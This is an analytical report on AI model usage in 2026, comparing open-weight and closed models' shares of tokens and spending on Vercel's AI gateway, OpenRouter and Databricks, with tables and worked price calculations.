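Vercel's open data, which anyone can reuse commercially with credit, allow a partial check. A researcher could mark the models whose weights are downloadable and add up their daily shares of tokens. Doing this for April, July and August would show how much the share rose under a single definition, and whether April's share was closer to 11% or 13%.

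However, the researcher could not reproduce the four-lab rule exactly. The export groups daily lab figures by who made each model and ranks hosts only by all-time usage, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek traffic ran on DeepSeek's own servers. It also contains no request logs or customer names. Outsiders can therefore check how Vercel classifies models, but they have to trust its token counts.

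## Shares of spending and the price of a token

Open-weight models' share of tokens nearly tripled between April and June, but Vercel found that their share of spending stayed under 4%. Their spending share then rose to 8.6% in July and 14% in August.

Dividing a group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives the price of its average token relative to the gateway's average. In July, open-weight models had 8.6% of spending and 36% of tokens, so their average token cost about a quarter (0.24) of the gateway's average. All other models had 91.4% of spending and 64% of tokens, so their average token cost 1.43 times the gateway's average, or about six times the open-weight average.

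| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Open-weight price relative to gateway average | Closed price as a multiple of open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | just under 0.14 | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 0.25 | 7.8 |

Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculated the same multiple for August. That multiple is somewhat larger than the gap in list prices. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-run analysis of 358 models, found that the median list price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open-weight models.

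Open-weight models' share of spending after August is less clear, because heise online's October notice that they had passed 70% of tokens did not include a spending share. If closed tokens still cost 7.8 times as much as open-weight ones, 70% of tokens would have been about 23% of spending, or 28% with July's smaller price gap. For 70% of tokens to make up half of spending, closed tokens would have had to cost only 2.3 times as much. Closed models therefore very probably still had most of the spending in September.

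### What list prices leave out

Because Vercel values traffic at list prices, its figures don't reflect discounts. If large customers get bigger discounts on closed models than on open-weight ones, the figures understate the open-weight share of actual spending.

Plausible discounts would not change these shares much. If every customer of closed models paid 25% below list price in August and every customer of open-weight models paid full price, the open-weight share of spending would have been 18% instead of 14%. Closed models would have to be discounted by about 84% on average for spending on the two groups to be equal.

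Unlike Databricks, Vercel doesn't say that it applies the lower rate for cached tokens, so it may overstate the cost of agents that reread long conversations.

The Vercel leaderboards contain no dollar amounts, but they allow a rough estimate of the gateway's average price. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth of that average per token. If there were ten input tokens for every output token and no discount for cached text, V4 Flash cost about $0.15 per million tokens. The gateway's average would then have been around $2.40 per million, or $24 million for every ten trillion tokens. Heavy caching would lower both prices.

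### Why the average price fell

In July, the gateway's tokens grew by 59% and its spending by 37%, so the average price per token fell by 13.6%. Vercel calculated that the average would have barely changed if customers had kept June's model mix. The drop came from customers shifting toward cheaper models rather than from labs cutting prices.

Suppose a gateway has two models, one costing $1 per million tokens and the other $10. If the cheaper model processes 40% of tokens, the average price is $6.40 per million. If its share rises to 50%, the average falls 14% to $5.50, though neither model's price has changed.

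The move towards open-weight models accounts for more than half of July's fall in the average token price. At June's prices, raising their share of tokens from 29% to 36% would have lowered the average by about 8.5%. Most of the rest came from a shift to cheaper closed models, which lowered the average price of a closed-model token by about 9% from June. Open-weight tokens became about 50% more expensive on average, which offset a little of the decline.

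OpenAI's token volume roughly doubled in July, mostly because of GPT-5-Nano, which cost about a sixth of the gateway's average price per token. OpenAI's average price fell to 58% of its June level. This could have happened even if no existing customer paid less, since a large amount of cheap new work lowers the average.

The month before, OpenAI's share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 10.3% while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, so Vercel estimated that OpenAI's price per token rose by about 50% relative to the market. Closed models as a group became about 12% more expensive per token in June. This increase offset the growth in cheap open-weight traffic and left the gateway's average price roughly flat.

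July's fall also looks less dramatic over a longer period. Vercel reported that tokens grew by 20% in May and spending by 43%, which raised the average price by almost 20%. July's decline mostly reversed that increase, returning the average to near its April level. Kitson reported a further fall of 23.2% in August, which left the average about 22% below April's.

The average token was not much cheaper in July than in April, even though open-weight models, which cost less, had gone from 11% to 36% of tokens by July. This was because the average closed token cost roughly 30% more. Google's cheap Flash models had made up a large part of closed traffic in April, but their share then shrank, and expensive models such as Claude Opus made up more of the rest.

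August's fall in the average price of a token came entirely from the shift towards open-weight models. The average price of a closed-model token rose about 5% that month, even though many Claude Fable 5 customers moved to a cheaper model.

The typical team's cost per token fell much less than the gateway's average. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both months, the median cost per token fell by 2.9% in July and 7.6% in August. Heavy users and new traffic probably contributed a lot to the larger falls in the overall average.

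Individual teams' costs varied widely around that median. In July, a quarter of these teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, and they had typically been paying well above the average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more, and they had typically been paying below it. Chance would produce some of this pattern, so it is not enough to show that teams paying high prices learned to economise while those paying low prices traded up. A team that ran one unusually expensive job in June would look thriftier in July even if it had not changed how it chose models.

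### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2

Open-weight models' share of spending rose by almost five percentage points in July, and DeepSeek contributed very little of that increase. Vercel attributed more than 90% of it to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, whose new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

Moonshot AI's share of all spending quadrupled to 2.3%, a gain of about 1.7 points. Z.ai must therefore have gained well over two points. Moonshot AI's gain may have been smaller because K3 was on sale for only the second half of July.

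DeepSeek had a quarter of the gateway's tokens but very little of the spending. At V4 Flash's price, those tokens would have come to about 1.6% of spending. DeepSeek's true share was probably a bit higher, because it also sold the more expensive V4 Pro. That leaves up to about 7% of spending for Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had about 11% of tokens. Their average token cost roughly 0.6 times the gateway's average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, cost slightly more, at just over two-thirds of the gateway's average.

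So DeepSeek largely accounted for the low average price of open-weight tokens in July. A customer who switched from Haiku to K3, an open-weight model, would not have saved much per token.

The four largest closed labs' combined share of spending fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, the lowest in Vercel's records. Anthropic's share rose, while OpenAI, Google and xAI together lost about ten points, with Google accounting for most of the decline. The four labs' combined revenue at list prices still rose by about 28% because total spending grew so fast.

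### Anthropic's premium

In July, Anthropic had 65.1% of spending and 29.8% of tokens, while all other labs together had 34.9% of spending and 70.2% of tokens. Anthropic's tokens therefore cost about 4.4 times as much on average as the other labs' tokens: (65.1/29.8) ÷ (34.9/70.2) ≈ 4.4. Vercel gives the same figure.

The premium rose from 3.4 in June to about its spring level in July. Vercel described this as a widening premium, but the shares for earlier months give a premium of about 4.5 in April and 3.9 in May.

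The ratio of Anthropic's average price per token to that of all other labs rose in July mainly because the other labs' average fell by about a quarter, as DeepSeek and GPT-5-Nano traffic grew. Anthropic's average hardly changed from June. Vercel attributed part of the increase in the ratio to the return of Claude Fable 5, which may have kept Anthropic's average from falling.

Vercel also argued that customers who wanted to spend less on Anthropic's models had to leave Anthropic, because it had no model in the lowest price range. In August, many spent less without leaving. Kitson reported that Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, while the cheaper Opus 5 reached 22.5%. Anthropic kept 64% of all spending that month, and its share had been at least 61% every month since December. Vercel's argument still holds for customers who want a model as cheap as V4 Flash.

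OpenAI's customers divide their spending in a similar way. From 4 to 16 September, its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol models accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens and 71% of its spending. The cheaper Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens for a ninth of the money, so a token from Astra or Sol cost at least 18 times as much on average as one from Luna or Nano. This gap is much larger than the one between closed and open-weight models as a whole, so a customer can save a great deal while staying with closed models.

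### Spending by type of work

Vercel first broke down spending by type of work in its May report, but the published figures contain an error. The token shares add up to about 120% and the spending shares to about 80%. The report lists back-office agents at 15% of tokens and 6% of spending, although its text describes back-office work as expensive.

In its April figures, Vercel seems to have swapped the token and spending columns in every row except personal assistants. Swapping those rows back makes both columns add up to 99.9%. It also puts back-office work at 5.8% of tokens and 15.0% of spending, close to the 5% and 14% that Vercel reported for June. The table shows the corrected figures.

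| Type of work | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to gateway average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.0 |
| Back-office agents | 5.8% | 15.0% | 2.6 |
| App generation | 7.0% | 11.2% | 1.6 |
| Sales | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3 |
| Coding agents | 21.8% | 20.4% | 0.9 |
| Education | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| Personal assistants | 40.0% | 19.6% | 0.5 |
| Other | 15.0% | 22.4% | 1.5 |

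The broad pattern lasted into summer. Business applications cost about twice as much per token as consumer ones in both April and June. In July, back-office agents' share of spending was still about two and a half times their share of tokens.

Prices also vary widely within a single type of work. Coding was the gateway's largest use by tokens in July. Vercel found that DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of coding spending. If Anthropic still had 28% of the tokens, as it did among coding agents in May, it cost about ten times as much per coding token as the average for all other labs.

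### Whether spending follows the cost of mistakes

Vercel explains all of these differences the same way it explains Claude's lead in back-office work, saying that "applications spend more per token when mistakes cost more".

The reasoning is sound but limited. Suppose a job costs 2 cents on a cheap model and 50 cents on an expensive one, and the cheap model gets 5% of jobs wrong while the expensive one gets 3% wrong. Using the expensive model for fifty jobs costs an extra $24 and prevents one mistake on average, so it is worth the money if a mistake costs more than $24.

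But the calculation also depends on the difficulty of the task, because that affects how much better the expensive model does. If both models got 3% wrong, the expensive one would be a waste of money even if mistakes were disastrous. If the cheap model could not do the job at all, a customer might pay for the expensive one even when little was at stake.

By August, Vercel's explanation put more weight on how difficult tasks are. It wrote that buyers sort models by what a task requires, then choose on price among those that are good enough. It also described Anthropic's premium as the gap between what cheap models can do and what Anthropic's customers need done. This claim about capability could be true even if mistakes cost every customer the same.

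The figures by type of work don't separate stakes from difficulty either. Vercel has no independent measure of how much mistakes harm its customers, so it infers the stakes from the kind of work. Its June edition even treated a use's share of spending as an indicator of how serious a wrong answer is, which makes the argument circular.

Some of the figures don't fit the explanation well. Vercel named coding agents among the uses where mistakes have serious consequences, yet coding tokens were slightly cheaper than average in April. Anthropic's price premium was largest in consumer applications, where mistakes are supposed to matter least. It had 7% of consumer tokens and 26% of consumer spending in April, so its tokens cost about 4.7 times as much as other labs'. In back-office work, the ratio was 2.7. Perhaps some consumer applications handle health or money, in which case these categories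 are too broad to test the explanation.

Price per token also varies partly for reasons unrelated to model choice. Work that involves a lot of writing costs more per token on average because output tokens are more expensive than input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens averages about $11 per million tokens. With 1,000 of each, the average is $24. Coding agents reread a lot of text between short outputs, which may be why their tokens look cheap even when the work is important.

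Habit may be another reason for Anthropic's large share of spending, though customers readily change individual models. The six-week half-life that Cawley reported suggests they have little attachment to any one model. In July, three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their model mix. Two days after GPT-6 Astra was added to the gateway, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models, despite costing twice as much per token as Sol.

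Vercel also pointed out that when Fable 5 returned, its traffic recovered to almost exactly its previous level, although nine in ten of its July users had never used it before. This is weaker evidence against habit than it seems, because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before its suspension and few teams had had time to try it.

Customers could still be loyal to a lab even if they often switch between its models. The teams that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August may have stayed with Claude because they were used to it, or they may have compared the alternatives and found Opus 5 the best value. The gateway's totals would be the same in both cases.

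Tooling is better supported as part of the explanation. Vaughan-Nichols quoted Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, as saying that enterprise adoption was still early and that developers' tools, including harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), "need to be adapted to be model-agnostic". That seems to conflict with Vercel's claim that "nothing locks a customer in" because switching takes one line. A team whose harness works best with Claude may keep paying for Claude even if another model could do the job.

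But tooling can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek already had about half of coding-agent tokens in May, so its models could evidently run in many coding tools. Anthropic also had 87% of back-office spending in April, and that work has little to do with programming tools.

Tunguz expects companies to concentrate their contracts on one or two vendors, and to keep using a model for a task once it handles that task well. A company that has committed to spending a fixed sum with Anthropic saves nothing by sending work to DeepSeek until it has used up that sum. Vercel would still value the company's Claude traffic at full list price, so the company would appear to be paying a premium for Claude even when switching wouldn't save it money. Vercel could test this by comparing teams that use their own lab accounts with teams that pay through Vercel, but its monthly editions combine the two.

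The spending on Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 is the best evidence that capability matters more than the barriers of habit, tools and contracts. Customers already had access to DeepSeek at less than a tenth of the price, yet they spent enough on the two new models to more than double the open-weight share of spending in a month. They were presumably paying for better results on hard tasks. The barriers may still have kept the amounts smaller than they would otherwise have been.

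## Whether existing work moved or new work was added

A lab can process more tokens and still lose share if the total grows faster. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 32% in June to 29.8% in July, but Vercel reported that the gateway's total volume grew by 59% that month. If the gateway processed 100 units of tokens in June, it processed 159 in July, and Anthropic's part rose from 32 units to 47.4, an increase of 48%.

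| Lab or group | June (units) | July (units) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32.0 | 47.4 | +48% |
| Google | 24.0 | 17.0 | −29% |
| OpenAI | 10.3 | 20.4 | +98% |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax | 29.0 | 57.2 | +97% |
| All others | 4.7 | 17.0 | more than tripled |
| Whole gateway | 100 | 159 | +59% |

Open-weight tokens nearly doubled and accounted for about 28 of the 59 units of growth. Google lost 7 units. Even if all of those went to open-weight labs, three-quarters of the open-weight increase would still have come from elsewhere.

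Some of it may still have come from Anthropic or OpenAI. A lab's total shows only the difference between what it gained and what it lost, so Anthropic could have lost 10 units to Kimi K3 and gained 25 from new projects. Claude Fable 5's volume recovered after it returned in July even though most of the teams using it were new, so a total can stay steady while many of the teams behind it change.

The longer record also shows growth at most labs. Total volume rose by about 20% in May, 29% in June and 59% in July, so 100 units in April became about 246 in July. Of those units, the four open-weight labs went from 11 to 89, Anthropic from 26 to 73 and OpenAI from 13 to 31, while Google fell from 38 to 26. Volume outside the four open-weight labs grew by about 77%. Until July, then, open-weight use mostly added to the gateway's total volume, and closed-model use did not shrink.

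Closed labs may still have missed out on business. If a company builds a new agent on DeepSeek that it would otherwise have built on Claude, Anthropic has lost a sale that never appeared in its totals. Token counts can't distinguish this case from one where Claude would have been too expensive for the project and Anthropic lost nothing.

### What August and September would have required

Neither Kitson nor heise online reported how much the gateway's total volume grew in August or September. The share of tokens outside the open-weight group fell from 64% in July to 44% in August, so the total had to grow by 45% for the number of those tokens to stay level. If the total had grown at June's rate, that number would have fallen by about 11%, while at July's rate it would have risen by about 9%.

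In September, open-weight models processed more than 70% of tokens, so the gateway's total had to grow by at least another 47% for closed models' volume to stay level. From July to September, the total had to grow by at least 113%. That is possible, since it grew by 105% between May and July, but it would have required even faster growth, so closed models more likely than not processed fewer tokens in September than in July. If Vercel widened its definition of open-weight between July and September, the required growth would be somewhat lower.

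The shift to open-weight models affected closed labs' revenue less than their token counts. Given August's spending shares and the 23.2% fall in the average price, closed models' revenue at list prices would have held steady if total tokens had grown by 38%. For Anthropic, the growth needed was 32%.

### Where particular models got their traffic

Vercel described the demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted". Its evidence was that traffic to the older Kimi models fell only slightly while K3 grew to 82% of the Kimi family's tokens. If the older models lost a tenth of their traffic, the family's total traffic ended July at about five times its starting level.

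This shows that K3's traffic was new to Kimi, but it could still have moved from another lab's models on the gateway. A team that moved an agent from Claude to K3, for example, would have left the older Kimi models' traffic unchanged. In the same edition, Vercel wrote that K3 and GLM 5.2 were the first open-weight models to run a meaningful share of workloads "historically owned by closed-weight labs". Those workloads may have been existing projects that had moved, or new projects of a kind that usually ran on closed models. Anthropic's tokens grew by 48% that month, so it can't have lost much existing work on balance.

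K3's new traffic also came from fairly few requests, since a typical K3 request used about twelve times as many tokens as a K2.5 request. If the other Kimi models resembled K2.5, K3 handled only about 28% of the family's requests at the end of July, and the family's total requests had grown by roughly a quarter. The number of tasks therefore grew far less than the fivefold increase in tokens, although the tasks were presumably longer and harder.

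Personal assistants offer a clearer case of existing work moving to an open-weight model. Google's share of personal-assistant tokens was 57% in June and fell by more than half in July, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. The category would have had to more than double in a month for Google's personal-assistant traffic to stay level, and Google's total traffic fell by 29%. Vercel's totals don't track individual teams, so one assistant running on Gemini could have shut down while another launched on DeepSeek. But switching is the simpler explanation, because the work was the same and the change happened within one month.

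Vercel found that almost none of the spending Google lost went to DeepSeek, but the work could still have moved there. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token, so a job that cost a dollar at the average price would have cost about six cents on V4 Flash. Most of the money would have disappeared even if all the work had moved to V4 Flash.

The best-documented move in August was from one closed model to another. Kitson's figures on Claude Fable 5, unlike lab totals, track the same teams over time. In those figures, more of the teams that cut back on Fable 5 went to Opus 5 than to any other model. Even if all the work that left Fable 5 went to Opus 5, it would account for only three or four percentage points of Opus 5's 22.5% share of spending, because Opus 5 cost about half as much per token. Most of the rest probably came from older Claude models, since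 Anthropic's overall share of spending barely changed.

### How many teams use open-weight models

By Vercel's count, roughly one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. A company that sends 1% of its requests to Qwen counts the same as one that has moved all of them to open-weight models. Citing this figure and the rising token share, Constellation Research hypothesized that open-weight models were "moving beyond developer experimentation". The figure shows that some large companies had gone past testing, but it covers a single month, so it can't show whether adoption was growing. In late August, Vercel's chief executive still considered enterprise adoption to be at an early stage, Vaughan-Nichols reported.

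The leaderboards give more recent data on teams of all sizes. The table shows the ten models with the highest reach on Vercel's list for 16 August to 13 November, and the percentage of teams that used each as their primary model. None of the ten is from the main open-weight labs.

| Model | Lab | Reach | Primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe AI | 19.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 15.8% | 6.9% |
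| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| text-embedding-3-small | OpenAI | 8.5% | 2.5% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 7.5% | 2.5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 7.0% | 3.7% |

Nine of the ten are closed models. One of those, text-embedding-3-small, converts text into lists of numbers that software can search and compare, so it doesn't compete with DeepSeek or Claude for writing and coding work.

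Jev doesn't compete with them directly either. TypeSafe AI introduced it on 15 September as a model for making decisions inside software. An application sends Jev context and a set of questions, and Jev answers each one in a fixed format, such as a score, a true-or-false value or a choice from a list, along with probabilities. Vercel suggests using it to choose an agent's next tool, decide whether a task should continue or stop, or check another model's output. TypeSafe AI reports that in its own tests Jev was up to 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than language models.

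Vercel's launch announcement does not mention downloadable weights or a licence, so it is unclear whether Jev is open-weight. Labs that publish weights usually say so, which makes it more likely that Jev is closed. If Jev were open-weight, the most widely used model on the gateway would be an open one, but that would be little evidence of whether teams preferred open-weight models for writing text or code. The token shares would also be unchanged, because Vercel's four-lab rule leaves out TypeSafe AI.

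Jev's lead may also come largely from teams trying it out of curiosity. Nearly 13% of paid teams tried it in its first 24 hours. It was the primary model for nearly two-thirds of the teams that used it, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though Jev writes no free text. Many of these teams probably signed up to try Jev and used little else. Vercel wrote that the next test was whether the early adoption would last.

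### How a majority of tokens fits with modest reach

Open-weight models could process most of the tokens even if only a few very large teams used them. Suppose 980 small teams each use a million tokens a day on closed models, and 20 large teams each use 115 million on open-weight ones. Then 2% of the teams use open-weight models, which process 70% of all tokens. If the large teams split evenly among four models, each model is used by 0.5% of teams.

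Many teams could also be using open-weight models even if no single model reaches a large share of teams. If 700 of 1,000 equal-sized teams each chose one of 35 open-weight models, each model could reach just 2% of teams, and the 35 models together would have 70% of the tokens.

Vercel's list of primary models suggests that this kind of spreading is not enough by itself. The nine models on the list were primary for 47.7% of teams, which leaves at most 52.3% for all other models, and those must include many closed ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet open-weight models had 56% of tokens in August and over 70% in September. With well under half of teams relying mainly on them, they could reach those shares only if those teams were larger than average, or if many teams whose primary model was closed also sent a large part of their work to several open-weight models.

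Such an uneven distribution would be normal for AI use. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) shows that, among American businesses in spending data from the company Ramp, 1% provided 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic received from the group. In October, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, about 625 times the median firm's $16.32. These figures cover spending, much of it on closed models, so they don't show who uses DeepSeek. But they make it plausible that a few hundred teams could account for most of the gateway's token count.

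Large teams also use more models. Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume*, a repost of Vercel's June edition, reports that most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more models in May, while most of the smallest applications used only one. So a typical small team adds to the reach of one model, often a well-known closed one. A large team can add an open-weight model for its highest-volume work and keep several closed models for the rest.

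Vercel could answer this question by publishing the percentage of all teams that use any open-weight model, as it did for enterprise customers in June. Adding up the percentages for individual models would not give this number, because a team that uses both DeepSeek and Kimi would be counted twice.

The open-weight share of the median team's tokens would be even more informative. A share close to 70% would mean the shift was broad, while one close to zero would mean large teams accounted for most of it. The median team's cost per token fell much less than the gateway's average in July and August, which suggests that large teams accounted for most of the shift, though new customers could have had the same effect. The share of open-weight traffic that came from the largest 1% of teams would also be useful.

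### How often teams change models

In July, three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and only one in six had a cost per token within 5% of the month before. However, a team's model mix can change without any existing job moving to a different model.

Suppose a team uses 100 million tokens a month on Claude and then adds an agent that uses 25 million on DeepSeek. Its mix has changed by 20%, but all of its earlier work is still on Claude. Upgrading from one version of Claude to the next would also change the mix, possibly by much more. The three-in-four figure shows that larger teams find it easy to use new models, but it doesn't measure how many moved from closed models to open-weight ones.

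Vercel would need to follow individual applications over time to tell whether existing work moved or new work was added. If an application's requests to Claude fell as its requests to DeepSeek rose, and its total stayed about the same, its owner had probably moved the work. If its requests to Claude stayed level, the DeepSeek requests were probably new work.

### What a six-week half-life means

The six-week half-life that Cawley reported could mean that a model loses half of its tokens in six weeks, which would mean that customers were leaving it. It could also mean that the model loses half of its share of all tokens, which can happen even if nobody leaves.

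If customers never moved existing jobs and sent all new work to new models, existing models would lose share while processing as many tokens as before. At the gateway's July growth rate of 59% a month, each would lose half its share in about six and a half weeks. At June's rate of 29%, it would take about twelve weeks. Something similar happened to the older Kimi models in July, when they fell to 18% of the Kimi family's tokens although their own traffic dropped only slightly. A six-week half-life of share is therefore possible with very little switching.

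Customer counts are a separate check because growth elsewhere doesn't reduce them. The investor Tunguz (2026) found in *The AI Colander* that AI models keep between high single digits and about 40% of their customers by the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for software companies. If customers leave at a steady rate, keeping 8% for five months implies a half-life of about six weeks, and keeping 40% implies about sixteen. Customers do leave models quickly, but a six-week half-life would be far too short for the models that keep their customers best.

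Tunguz also said that a frontier model stays in the lead for an average of 41 days, almost exactly six weeks. The match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if heavy users switched whenever a better model appeared.

Many small teams don't seem to switch to newer models quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still the primary model for 3.7% of teams in the three months to mid-November, although Google had since released versions 3.0, 3.5 and 3.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 10.2% of teams, although Haiku 5.5 was available. If most traffic runs on models less than two months old, the teams that stay with much older ones are probably small. A half-life based on tokens therefore mainly describes how the largest users behave.

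The open-weight share depends on which models customers choose next. Suppose half of the gateway's share passes to newer choices every six weeks, whether through switching or new work, and open-weight and closed models lose share at the same rate. To go from 36% in July to 56% in August and 70% in September, open-weight models would have needed to win about nine-tenths of the newly placed traffic in both months. To stay at 70%, they would need to win 70% of it. If customers began to divide newly placed traffic evenly between open-weight and closed models, the open-weight share would fall from 70% to 60% in six weeks and to 55% in twelve.

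Closed models can attract customers quickly too. Kitson reported that GPT-6 Astra accounted for 7.7% of all spending on the gateway in its first 12 days, more than twice as much as Claude Fable 5.1, which had launched two days earlier at the same price. An expensive model like Astra has little effect on token shares. A closed lab could change those shares much faster with a cheap model good enough to win over DeepSeek's largest users, since those teams have shown they will switch models.

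## What other usage records show

Use of open-weight models grew during 2026 in every record that tracks it over time. By autumn, their measured share ranged from about a fifth of usage among enterprises to around 70% of tokens for the most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that many individual developers use. Most of that gap is probably because the records cover different kinds of customers.

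### OpenRouter

Like Vercel's gateway, OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, according to Sina's *人们用AI在做什么？* (2026). Tunguz (2025) read the study as showing a steady open-weight share of 22% to 25%, with a brief peak of 35%. NeuronFeed put the share at roughly a third in late 2025, citing a Mozilla report that counts any model with downloadable weights as open. The estimates may differ because the lower one is an average and the higher one a recent level. Both are well above the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway, which was less than 10% of tokens in December 2025.

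Tunguz's post on the study also included the conclusion that even "drastic cost differences" did not fully shift demand, so closed labs could keep charging more for critical work. Demand on OpenRouter shifted substantially over the next six months. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese open-weight labs' share of tokens rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to mid-April. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, dated the change later, writing that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction in March to more than half by summer. Codesota counted only the top nine entries in OpenRouter's weekly charts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

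In a post of 2 June, Tunguz calculated that open-weight models received 69.1% of the tokens that went to models named in OpenRouter's charts, and closed models received 30.9%. The charts name only the most used models and combine the rest as "Others", so these shares cover only popular models. If less popular models are more often closed, the open-weight share of all tokens was lower. Some of the traffic was also testing. Tunguz found that use surges when new open models launch, although volume has settled at a higher level after each group of launches.

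OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* count both input and output tokens, and leave out requests that customers keep private. In the week to 6 September, the ten most used models processed 75.6 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, was second with 12.9 trillion. The other nine came from labs that release open-weight models, but it is unclear whether the weights of the leader, Tencent's Hy4 preview, were available at the time. Open-weight models had 83% of the top ten's tokens if Hy4 preview is included, and 64% if it isn't.

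Luna had quickly reached second place, with its tokens up 66% in a week. NeuronFeed had earlier reported that the seven most used models on OpenRouter all had downloadable weights, but an inexpensive closed model could evidently still attract a lot of traffic there.

By late November, OpenRouter was processing 210 trillion tokens a week, up from 7.18 trillion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion of them, or 31% of the total. That version, another version of V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash together processed 92.6 trillion.

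Those three open-weight models alone had 71% of the top nine's tokens, so the open-weight share among the top nine was at least that high. This is close to Tunguz's figure for June. The share for the whole platform is much less certain. The same three models had 44% of all tokens, and about 38% went to models outside the top nine. If the three American models in the top nine were closed, the overall open-weight share could have been from 44% to 91%. OpenRouter's rankings page doesn't show the overall split, but Lambert notes that the company reports one through its API, which lets other programs retrieve its data.

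News coverage of OpenRouter often compares countries rather than open-weight and closed models. Yicai Global reported that Chinese models' tokens fell 6.7% in the week to 22 November, while American models' tokens rose by almost 30%. These totals seem to cover only the top nine models, so they may not show a wider move back towards closed models. In the week to 6 September, the seven Chinese models in the top nine add up to 56.7 trillion tokens. Adding the following week's 7.9% rise gives 61.2 trillion, the same total that Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives for all Chinese models that week.

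A Chinese model that slips from ninth place to tenth therefore drops out of the Chinese total entirely. In the November week, the three leading models together gained about 9 trillion tokens, so the decline came entirely from other Chinese models, some of which may simply have left the top nine.

### Databricks

Databricks sells software that companies use to store and analyse their data. Its Unity Gateway does much the same job as Vercel's gateway, but for larger organisations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens on Unity Gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, based on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations.

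Databricks counts seven model families as open-weight: GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma. It counts Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as closed. Its definition of open-weight is wider than Vercel's four-lab rule because it includes models from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Google.

However, the 30.9% covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. Companies can also use the gateway to reach models through outside providers. A company with its own Anthropic or OpenAI contract might well send its Claude or GPT requests that way while running DeepSeek on Databricks's servers, so the open-weight share of all gateway traffic is probably lower than 30.9%.

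Some of the growth after July may also have come from Databricks hosting more models. A company that wanted to use GLM 5.2 on Databricks had to wait until Databricks added it.

Most of the increase had happened by September. Le Monde Informatique cited an analysis by Tunguz in which the share peaked at about 33% that month and then levelled off at around 31%, while OpenAI was cutting prices sharply. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) states that OpenAI cut Luna's price by more than 80% to win share. The timing is consistent with the cuts causing the plateau, but Le Monde Informatique cautioned that it doesn't establish that they did.

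Databricks breaks down spending by lab separately for closed and open-weight models, so its figures don't show the open-weight share of total spending. If closed tokens cost six to eight times as much as open-weight tokens on Databricks, as they did on Vercel, the open-weight models' 30.9% of tokens would have made up roughly 5% to 7% of spending.

Customers on the two gateways appear to buy closed models differently. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reported that Anthropic had 61.5% of closed-model tokens on Databricks and 70.1% of closed-model spending. Its tokens therefore cost about 1.5 times as much as those of other closed labs. On Vercel's gateway in July, they cost about 2.8 times as much. Databricks's customers may use more of the expensive models from OpenAI and Google, and Databricks also applies the lower rate for cached text, which could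 narrow the gap.

Another Databricks measure exaggerates how much companies changed their habits. The share of companies that had used only one provider fell from 64% in July to 28% on 2 November. But Databricks counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, even if only once. A company that tried a second provider for an afternoon in August would still count as using two in November, so the single-provider share would tend to fall even if no company's habits changed.

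### Companies that host open-weight models

Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten rent out servers that run open-weight models. Lambert wrote in early November that Fireworks had just announced it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. That is more than 280 trillion a week, a third more than all of OpenRouter processes. Fireworks also said this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer.

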